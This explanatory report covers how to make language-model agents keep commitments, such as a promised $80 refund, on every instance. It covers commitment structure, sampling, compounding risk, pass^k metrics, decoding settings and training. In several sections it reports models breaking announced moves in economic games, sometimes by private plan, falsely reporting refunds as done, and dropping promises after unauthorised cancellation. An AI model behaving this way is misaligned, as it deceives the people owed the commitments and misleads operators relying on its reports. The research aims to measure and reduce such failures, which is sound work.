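# Engineering language models to keep commitments in every instance

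## What keeping a commitment every time asks of a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next pieces. Companies now run these models as agents, connecting them to tools that book rooms, send messages or move money, and the models tell people what they will do with those tools. Some of these statements are commitments, which are promises to another party to do something, or not to do it, when a stated condition holds. Because chance affects each choice of the next piece, a model that keeps a commitment in almost every case can still break it in the next one. To prevent this, engineers can use techniques that remove chance from the computation or stop a bad output before it has any effect.

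A refund is a good test case because anyone can check it against a bank statement. Suppose an online shop's service agent has promised a customer a refund of exactly $80 if a jacket comes back by Friday, and the jacket arrives on Thursday. The agent can break the commitment by paying the wrong amount, such as $74 after wrongly deducting postage, or by not paying at all.

### The parts of a commitment

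Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which separately built programs deal with one another, needed an account of promising that an outsider could check. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) described a commitment as a relation among a debtor, a creditor, a condition that discharges the debt when it becomes true, and the group whose norms govern the arrangement. Singh left out time for simplicity. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) gave the triggering condition and the promised action a time interval each, with the trigger's interval first. One of its examples, paying $5 by one date in return for a book by an earlier date, has the same structure as the refund. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds on both accounts and divides a commitment into six parts, which the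 refund fills as follows.

| Part | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | the service agent, acting for the shop |
| Creditor | the customer |
| Condition | the jacket comes back by Friday |
| Action | pay exactly $80 |
| Time window | within three days of the jacket's arrival |
| Release | the customer, or someone with authority to do so, calls the refund off |

Singh judges a commitment by what happens in the world, regardless of what goes on inside the debtor, and so do Fornara and Colombetti. The definition can therefore be applied to a language model without a theory of its mind.

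The example adds a three-day window to what the agent told the customer, because a refund promised with no deadline could stay outstanding forever without breaking the commitment. Chopra and Singh (2015), describing *Cupid*, a language for specifying commitments as database queries, point out that a careless choice of deadline can leave a commitment that nobody ever violates.

Chopra and Singh also distinguish a commitment as written from its instances, the individual occasions on which it applies. Once the customer returns the jacket, their claim to the $80 becomes unconditional. Payment within three days discharges it, and failure to pay by then violates it. If the customer doesn't return the jacket by Friday, the instance expires without a breach. A violation stays on the record, even if the customer receives a generous voucher the next week. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant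 who fails to ship must refund 110% of the payment within nine days. They write this compensation as a further commitment, triggered by the violation of the earlier one.

An agent that wrongly treats itself as released from a promise will fail to keep it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the power of release to the person owed the promise, anyone that person names, and anyone the operator's rules authorise. A warehouse worker who tells the agent not to bother with a promised refund has no such power. Yet OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped a promise made to someone else in 83% of runs when a colleague without authority directly cancelled it and the model's instructions didn't specify who may cancel.

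An agent can also fail to pay a refund when nobody interferes. Tang and colleagues distinguish promises that no available tool could carry out, promises for which the right tool exists but the agent never calls it, and false reports that the action is already done. In the shop, the customer would get a friendly message about a refund in all three cases but wouldn't receive the money.

### How a model produces an output

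A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The loop continues until it reaches a stop token or a length limit (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

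Suppose that only two tokens, "80" and "74", have any real chance of appearing as the amount in the payment instruction, and that the logit of "80", the right amount, is higher by 6.9. Softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, so the odds in favor of "80" are e to the power 6.9, or about 1,000 to 1, and the model writes the right amount 99.9% of the time. Doubling the lead to 13.8 raises the odds to about a million to one. Because an exponential is never zero, "74" keeps some probability at any finite lead unless another mechanism removes it.

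The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at its steps:

P(response) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ given t₁) × … × p(tₙ given t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in order, and every factor also depends on the prompt. A breach can usually be worded in many ways. The agent might pay $74, or $800, or write a kind note and pay nothing, and each of these has countless variants. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) therefore add up the probabilities of all complete responses to a given prompt that satisfy a requirement. One minus this total is the probability of a breach. Computing the sum exactly is infeasible for all but very short responses, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Most of these responses are individually very improbable and seldom appear in test runs, but together they may account for a good part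 of the risk.

### A rate and an occasion

A system's policy is its whole mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs. The word comes from reinforcement learning, and *N-GRPO* (2026) uses it for a language model that takes a prompt and the text so far and returns logits. A deployed agent's policy also includes the operator's instructions, the sampling settings and any program that inspects or alters the output, since all of them affect which outputs the agent produces and how often.

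"It keeps the commitment 99.9% of the time" describes a policy. "It keeps the commitment this time" describes an instance, and once the three days are over it is simply true or false. The customer with the jacket has either $80 or a grievance, and the 999 refunds that went to other people do nothing for that customer. Per-instance reliability means keeping the commitment on every occasion, as opposed to a high share of occasions. (Whether a rate is nonetheless the right standard by which to judge a commitment is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

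A rate also doesn't show how the breaches are distributed. Two shops could have agents that each keep 99.9% of their refund commitments. In one, every refund carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk. In the other, the agent fails every time a message has a particular wording, perhaps a mention of a gift card, which one customer in 1,000 uses, and it never fails otherwise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of average accuracy, which cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate. One remedy it proposes is a consistency score, calculated by running each task several times, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks. Consistency is worth measuring, but a high score doesn't mean that an agent keeps its commitments. The shop with evenly spread risk scores 0.996,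 while the shop with the gift-card fault scores a perfect 1, because an agent that fails every time on a task is entirely consistent on it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a catastrophic outcome in 1% of cases if the other 99% were harmless. They instead treat avoiding violations as a hard constraint, as in aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

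### Three meanings of "every instance"

For an agent, keeping a commitment in every instance can mean keeping it on every run of the same prompt. The customer's message, the return record and the instructions stay the same, and only the sampled tokens vary. Benchmark designers write the probability of succeeding on all k runs as pass^k.

"Every time" can also mean under every prompt to which the commitment applies. Customers phrase the same request differently, write in different languages, attach photographs or complain about the courier first, and a guarantee for one prompt does not extend to similar ones. Rabanser and colleagues test for this separately by rephrasing instructions, such as "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", and comparing success before and after. Wadhwa and colleagues also distinguish between one prompt and many. Their basic result covers every response to a single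 prompt. To cover many prompts, they sample from a specified distribution and attach a statistical confidence to the result. They did this for five openly available models, using adversarial instructions wrapped around requests. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of those contexts left the chance of an acceptable response below the required threshold, on every task and model tested.

Finally, the phrase can cover each step of one long task. To pay the refund, the agent may have to find the order, read the arrival date, look up the agreed sum, fill in the payment instruction and send it. A commitment never to disclose the customer's card number applies at every step, so the agent has many chances to break it within a single task.

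### How small risks accumulate

Suppose the shop owes refunds to 1,000 customers, and the agent keeps each commitment with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of an unbroken record drops below one half at the 693rd refund. At any rate below 100%, this chance falls with each added refund.

| Reliability per instance | No breach in 100 | No breach in 1,000 | No breach in 10,000 |
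|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Making a breach ten times less likely in each instance lets a model handle roughly ten times as many instances at the same overall risk. A shop that wants a 99% chance of handling 1,000 refunds without a breach needs the probability of a breach to be about one in 100,000 for each refund.

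This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that outcomes are independent. At 99.9% reliability, the expected number of breaches in 1,000 refunds is one whether or not the outcomes are independent, but dependence affects how the breaches cluster. If a single hidden fault spoils either all 1,000 refunds or none, there is a 99.9% chance of no breaches and a 0.1% chance that every refund is breached.

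Repeated runs of one prompt are close to independent, since each run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Different prompts can carry different risks, and this lowers the chance of keeping the commitment every time. For a given average rate, that chance is highest when independent instances all carry equal risk. The shop with the gift-card fault also averages 99.9%, but it is certain to break the commitment once it has received all thousand kinds of message.

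The simple formula fits steps within a long task least well. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from the same formula. It gives an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time less than an even chance of a flawless run by step 69. They call this only a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and because one error can make the next more likely. In their illustrative model, each step has a 3% chance of introducing a mistake, and each uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no repairs, the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps is about 10%. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an existing mistake at each step, that rises to about 60%.

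The benchmark *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) links up to 20 dependent subtasks into one chain. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 solved single subtasks 94.9% of the time. If successes were independent, that rate would predict about 35% success on a full chain, but the observed rate was 72.7%. The difference arises partly because an agent that can handle the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later parts too. It also arises because the benchmark grades only the final subtask and the earlier checks on which later work depends.

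That lenience suits a task better than a commitment. A programmer does not mind if an agent wrote a faulty line at step 7 and fixed it at step 12. With the refund, a misread price is also harmless if the agent corrects it before sending the payment. But a card number disclosed at step 7 stays disclosed, whatever the agent does later. For commitments like this, the relevant measure is the chance that the agent gets through every step without a breach, and correcting a mistake helps only if the agent does so before the mistake causes a breach.

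### Five kinds of technique

Less random decoding favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and greedy decoding, the limiting case, always picks the token with the highest logit. Exactly repeatable computation ensures that the same input gives the same logits on every run, whatever other requests the server is handling. Self-consistency, a form of voting, samples several outputs for one input and keeps the most common one. Constrained generation removes tokens that would break a formal rule before each token is chosen, so a payment instruction might allow only the amount 80. Output checking uses a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects the agent's finished output before it reaches the bank.

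## How often models keep their stated commitments across repeated trials

Without these techniques, language models often break their stated commitments. In a set of economic games, nine models departed from their announced moves in more than half of the situations. On a benchmark of business tasks such as refunds and booking changes, the most dependable of 18 models succeeded on all 20 attempts for fewer than half of the tasks. The right remedy depends on whether the model would have behaved differently in another run on the same input.

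### Slips and settled tendencies

Suppose the shop's agent pays $74 instead of the promised $80. If the error came from random sampling, as in the earlier example, the agent would almost certainly pay the right amount on another run with the same input.

The agent may instead have misread the returns policy and concluded that it should deduct postage from every refund. The token "74" then has the higher logit, and the agent pays $74 on nearly every run, so the breach is the model's usual behavior in that situation.

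Always choosing the token with the highest logit would prevent the slip, but it would make the misreading cause a breach on every run instead of 95% of them. The customer receives $74 in both cases, so distinguishing a slip from a misreading requires repeating the run with the same input and counting how often the agent pays $74. An agent that pays the right amount on half of its runs falls between these cases, and has no reliable tendency to pay correctly for an engineer to protect.

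### Announced moves in one-shot games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games from economics. In one game, the diner's dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally, and each diner orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone is better off if all order the cheap dish than if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish because the others share its cost.

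The researchers gave each model the rules, the move it had publicly announced and the other players' announced moves, then asked for its actual choice. Each game lasted one round, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty beyond its effect on the payoff. The researchers tested the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. They asked each model five times per situation and counted its most common answer as its decision.

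On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of situations. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and the small model Qwen3-30B had the lowest, at 29.4%. The other seven fell between 54% and 67%. The models departed from the announced move 72.9% of the time when a different move would benefit them without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense.

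These numbers are only a loose measure of promise-breaking, because the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. They did this so that every model would face the same situations. The prompt also told each model to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues expect that a model willing to break an assigned announcement would probably break its own as well, but this experiment doesn't test that.

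In some cases, models seem to ignore their announcements. The situations cover every possible announcement equally, so a player that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three games with two moves and five times out of six in the three games with six moves, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini also averaged exactly 66.7%, with rates of 50% in every two-move game and 83% in every six-move game. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models, most of it showed little or no sign that the model had noticed the conflict.

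The five answers per situation give some indication of whether a model broke its announcements occasionally or consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its announcement in more than half of the situations, yet gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of them. Most of its breaches must therefore have been unanimous, which suggests a settled tendency. Qwen3-30B was unanimous in only 22.2% of situations, so its decisions depended much more on random variation between answers. The evidence is weaker for models in between, because the agreement figures don't separate kept announcements from broken ones. Majority voting also leaves some slips uncounted, since a model that broke its announcement in two of five answers was recorded as keeping it.

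### Planned breaches in repeated games

In a later experiment, the models wrote their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and chose its move after seeing all the announcements. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, and ran every condition 20 times. When all five agents used the same model, each pairing of model and game produced 1,000 decisions.

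Across those 18 pairings, the agents broke their announcements in 49% of decisions on average. In about 79% of these breaches, the agent's private plan had already named a different move from the one it then announced. The rates varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everyone suffers a larger loss. Llama-4-Maverick broke between about 10% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game.

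A rate of 98.6% over 20 repetitions is good evidence of a stable tendency. The private plans are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the last prompt of each round showed the agent its own plan, which agents unsurprisingly usually followed. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the move.

Unplanned breaches were not necessarily random slips either. GPT-5.2 made them in 27.9% of its decisions in the volunteer's dilemma. It chose after seeing the other players' announcements, and another player's offer to volunteer is a good reason to withdraw one's own. An agent that withdraws whenever it sees such an offer also has a settled tendency, though one that appears only under that condition. Replaying the same final decision many times would show whether the breaches were random or followed such a tendency, but the experiment did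 not do this.

The rates also changed with experience. In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. The rate fell because the agents mostly stopped announcing that they would order the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one, so their payoffs hardly changed. An agent can therefore improve its record by promising less, which is honest but leaves the other diners no better off.

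Some broken announcements harmed nobody. Groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one in nearly every round, and each agent earned almost exactly what full cooperation would have paid. But when a single Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and it earned an average of 0.02 per round while the others earned 2.62.

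### Counting successes over repeated runs

A refund agent usually has no payoff to gain from breaking its word. To learn how reliably such agents do what they are supposed to do, researchers give them the same task many times. Two measures with nearly identical names summarise the results: pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then for that task:

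pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. As k increases, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) rises and pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) falls, unless the agent's result on each task is always the same. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works should care about pass@8. A shop that sends eight bank transfers should care about pass^8, because every transfer has to be correct.

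The following agents both succeed on 90% of runs.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | practically 100% | 43% |

The agent with a pass^8 of 90% fails the same tasks every time, like the shop with the gift-card fault. The agent with a pass^8 of 43% can do every task but slips at random, so it has a less than even chance of doing any given task correctly eight times in a row. The gap between pass@k and pass^k distinguishes the two agents.

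Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass^k from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible sets of eight, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which here is 100%. Simply raising the observed rate to the eighth power would give 43% for pass^8, and this shortcut is too high on average. The exact estimator is correct on average but crude for any one task, which is why it needs many tasks.

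The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated customers and change database records, for example to issue refunds or cancel bookings. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts about 2% of the time. Its chance of success must therefore have varied widely between tasks, and some of its failures came from tasks it failed on most attempts.

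### Business tasks repeated 20 times

More recent models still show a wide gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. An agent talks to a simulated user, looks up the company's policy and changes records with the tools provided. A program compares the final database with the required one and fails the run if a change is missing, wrong or unasked for. The tasks don't begin with a promise, but many are things that service agents promise to do. Each task has at least one workable solution, so a failure doesn't mean the task was impossible.

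The researchers ran every task 20 times with each of 18 models. It is much easier to tell occasional slips from consistent tendencies with 20 runs than with five votes.

| Model | Average success | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1–19 times | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
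| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but their failures are spread differently across tasks. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs were on tasks that it never passed. For Kimi-K3 the share was about 14%, and it passed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once. Removing randomness or voting over several runs could help Kimi-K3 a lot on the tasks it usually passes, but neither would help much with the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed every time.

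The columns divide the tasks imperfectly. A task that an agent passed three times out of 20 belongs with its consistent failures, even though the result varied. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs, so some tasks in the last column probably still carry a real risk of failure. The input also varied slightly, because another language model played the user and worded its replies differently each time. Some of the variation in results may therefore be a consistent response to wording rather than randomness.

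A failed run often looked like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 67% the agent had also called a tool to change a record, and its last tool response contained no explicit error. A shop that judged its agent by these signs would count most of the failures as kept commitments.

A task that every run fails may also have a faulty answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. An agent that correctly follows the rules on a faulty task is marked as failing every time, so its record looks the same as that of an agent that consistently breaks them. Li and colleagues checked their tasks individually and inspected full records of runs to find such defects, so faulty answer keys are less of a concern for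 Thinkingbox.

### Where the variation comes from

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general assistant benchmark. Success on single attempts improved considerably over that period, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on some attempts. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always choose the same one. The researchers turned off sampling randomness where a model allowed it, so randomness in choosing tokens can't explain all of the variation.

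Unclear instructions explain some of the inconsistency across repeated trials. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent, based on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks but succeeded every time on only about 36%, so its results were mixed on roughly 42%. The researchers then used the program that graded each task to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what counted as success. The share of tasks that this agent passed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%.

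An agent with an ambiguous instruction may follow one reasonable reading in one run and another in the next. The results would vary as they would with random errors, although each choice makes sense by itself. The remedy is to settle the meaning before the agent starts. A commitment like the shop's, with an exact sum and a deadline, is therefore better than a promise to "sort out the refund soon".

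Models also score lower on longer tasks in some domains. Khanal and colleagues gave ten openly available models 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and awarded partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Three runs per task in each set-up are enough to show that reliability declines, but too few to show much about whether the failures on a particular task are slips.

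### Commitments about how the work is done

Most of these benchmarks grade the result, but a commitment may concern how the agent reaches it. Suppose the customer asks the shop's agent to confirm the bank details before it sends the $80. The agent agrees, then immediately pays the account on file without confirming the details. The database still shows the right amount on the right day. For 477 of its 507 tasks, Thinkingbox checks only the final records and the changes made to them, so it would miss this kind of breach. Shin's *The Compliance Gap* (2026) examines such failures, in which a model accepts an instruction about process and then breaks it.

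Catching such a breach requires reading the whole record of the run. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model do this for τ-bench, looking for violations of four rules, including that the agent must verify the customer's identity and get the amount of every transaction right. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model.

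## Reducing randomness when the output is chosen

The simplest way to make an agent behave more uniformly is to change how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. An operator can lower the temperature, discard unlikely tokens or always take the most likely token. These settings reduce the differences between runs of the same prompt. They don't change which tokens the model rates as most likely, so an agent that is most likely to pay the wrong amount will pay it more consistently. The makers of several leading models have also stopped letting customers adjust these settings.

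### Temperature

The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the top token has a probability of 54.6/63.0, or about 87%. At a temperature of 0.5, the divided logits are 8, 4 and 0, and the top token's probability rises to about 98%.

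| Temperature | Token with logit 4 | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 2 in a billion | practically 0 |

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If "80" is favoured over "74" by 1,000 to 1, halving the temperature makes the odds a million to 1, which easily meets the shop's target of one breach in 100,000 refunds. Halving the temperature helps little when the two tokens are nearly tied. If the logit of "80" is higher by only 0.1, the agent writes "74" 47.5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 45% at 0.5. If the agent has misread the returns policy and favours "74" by 19 to 1, halving the temperature raises the breach rate from 95% to 99.7%.

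However low the temperature, no token's probability reaches zero, because an exponential is never zero.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Three common settings give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The system then discards the other tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

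With the three tokens above, at a temperature of 1, a top-k of 2 removes the last token. A top-p of 0.9 also removes it, because the first two tokens together hold 98.4% of the probability. A min-p of 0.2 sets the threshold at a fifth of the top token's 86.7%, or 17.3%, so only the top token remains.

All three rules select tokens by probability alone, regardless of whether a token would break the commitment. If the wrong amount, "74", has a 12% chance, a top-p of 0.9 keeps it. If the agent has misread the policy and the right amount, "80", has only an 8% chance, the same setting removes "80" and makes a breach certain. The rules also work one token at a time, so they rarely block a breach made of ordinary words, such as a friendly message that the refund is on its way when the agent has sent nothing. Removing a token because it would break the commitment requires a formal rule, as in constrained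 generation.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding works like sampling, except that at each step the system takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. Operators request this by setting the temperature to zero. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so the software treats zero as an instruction to take the top token.

The system never reconsiders an earlier token, so it can produce a response that is not the most probable one and does not keep the commitment. Suppose the jacket has arrived and the agent can begin its output with any of three tokens.

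| Opening | Probability | What follows | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the customer | 40% | One of four equally likely thank-you notes, with no payment | Broken |
| A call to the payment tool | 35% | A payment of $80 | Kept |
| A call to the order-lookup tool | 25% | A price check, then a payment of $80 | Kept |

With sampling, the agent keeps the commitment 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, it always opens with a message and never pays. The note it sends has a probability of only 10% (40% times 25%), while an immediate payment has 35%. A search for the most probable complete response would find the payment here, but only because the 40% is divided among four thank-you notes. If there were only one possible note, it would have the full 40%, and the most probable response would break the commitment.

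Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop of repeated text. Google Cloud advises users whose model generates text endlessly to raise the temperature to at least 0.1. An agent caught in this loop would never send the refund, and retrying with the same prompt would fail the same way.

### From some runs to some prompts

If the computation is exactly repeatable, greedy decoding gives the same output every time for a fixed prompt. A prompt on which the agent breaches a commitment 2% of the time under sampling will have a breach rate of either 0% or 100% under greedy decoding. The rate is usually 0%, but the greedy response can be a breach, because a long response can be very improbable as a whole even when each token was the most probable at its step.

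Suppose customers ask for their refunds in 1,000 equally common wordings, and a single token determines whether the agent pays correctly.

| Wordings | Breach rate with sampling | Breach rate with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 980 wordings | 1% | 0% |
| 20 wordings | 51% | 100% |
| Average | 2% | 2% |

The average hasn't changed, but a customer who uses one of the 20 wordings that fail under greedy decoding now never gets the right refund, even by asking again in the same words. With sampling, asking again would work about half the time.

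The shop can at least test a prompt once and rely on the result for as long as the model, the settings and the computation stay the same. But that result covers only the exact prompt, and changing a name, date or order number creates a new prompt.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a request changes the logits. With sampling, a small change in the logits changes the probabilities only slightly. If the logit for "80", the right amount, goes from 0.1 above the logit for "74" to 0.1 below it, the chance of paying the right amount falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. With greedy decoding, the same change takes the agent from always paying the right amount to never paying it.

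Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, measured how accurate greedy answers remain when questions are reworded. They used four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They made three altered versions of each task: paraphrases, small edits such as swapped synonyms, and rewrites meant to confuse the model without changing the right answer. One of the 17 models they tested, a Claude model, kept between 79% and 82% of its original accuracy, depending on the task. If it answered 90 of 100 original questions correctly, it would get about 71 to 74 right after rewording.

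Ordinary customers don't try to confuse the agent, and many of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current refund agent may do better. But a fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because some go from wrong to right. Amounts can change as well as labels, and *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) warns that even a minor rephrasing can move a model to a different number.

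It is hard to predict which rewordings will matter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measures how far seven kinds of prompt change shift the internal representations of 11 models. In two model families, smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of the prompt and larger ones to changes in the first half. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests of 26 kinds of rewording on 120 tasks. Changes to word forms improved the summarization results of one large model, Command R+, by 23.6%, but reduced those of two small models by about 16%. A wording that works well with one model may therefore cause breaches after the shop switches to another.

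In an experiment in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rephrased text, and the choice between greedy decoding and sampling affected the number of distinct sentences much more than the choice between two prompts did. However, the experiment measured variety, and a single changed token can make a refund go wrong.

For an agent that operates a computer, the screen is also part of the prompt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, which could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed. The agents sampled their outputs, so the experiment shows sensitivity to the input but doesn't measure how often a greedy choice would change.

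### Training the model to prefer the committed action

Developers can also make the committed action more probable through training. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples in which the agent pays the promised $80 and adjust its weights to make each token in those examples more likely.

Further training soon yields much smaller reductions in the probability of a breach. In a simplified case with two tokens, where training adjusts the logits directly, each step increases the right token's logit lead by 2η(1 − p), where p is that token's current probability and η is the small, constant step size. Once p is close to 1, the probability of a breach after t steps is roughly 1/(2ηt). Making a breach ten times less likely therefore takes ten times as many steps, and the probability never reaches zero.

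In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and developers reward the good ones. Many current methods score each response against others to the same prompt, so a group in which every response keeps the commitment provides nothing to learn from. At a breach rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain no breach. Developers can get more from each example by looking for the prompts on which the agent fails and training on those. This also addresses the weakness of greedy decoding, since it can correct the unlucky wordings themselves. (Another kind of training widens the gap between the top two tokens to protect against rounding errors.)

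Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made an agent's results vary less without changing its weights. They started from clarified instructions, extracted plans for the tasks, and refined the plans over two rounds. The average success rate of their GPT-5 agent rose from 68.1% to 72.5%, and the share of tasks it completed on all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. The gap between the two figures narrowed from 10.5 to 7.4 points, so the agent also became more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't benefit, and its success on all three runs fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

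### Which models still accept these settings

Customers of the leading AI companies often can't choose greedy decoding. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has not supported custom temperature or top-p values since its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove both settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, so its users can't set a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, but a shop that switched it off to set the temperature to zero might lose the reasoning that leads the agent to the right amount.

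Tang and colleagues ran into this restriction in October 2026, when they used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade other models' promises and couldn't set the temperature to zero. The model still returned identical outputs on repeated calls, though the researchers note that nothing guarantees this. They stored every output so that they could repeat their analysis without calling the model again. A shop could also store answers and reuse them for identical requests, but this wouldn't help with new requests.

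Anthropic has similar limits. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 as the only permitted values, which leave sampling almost unrestricted.

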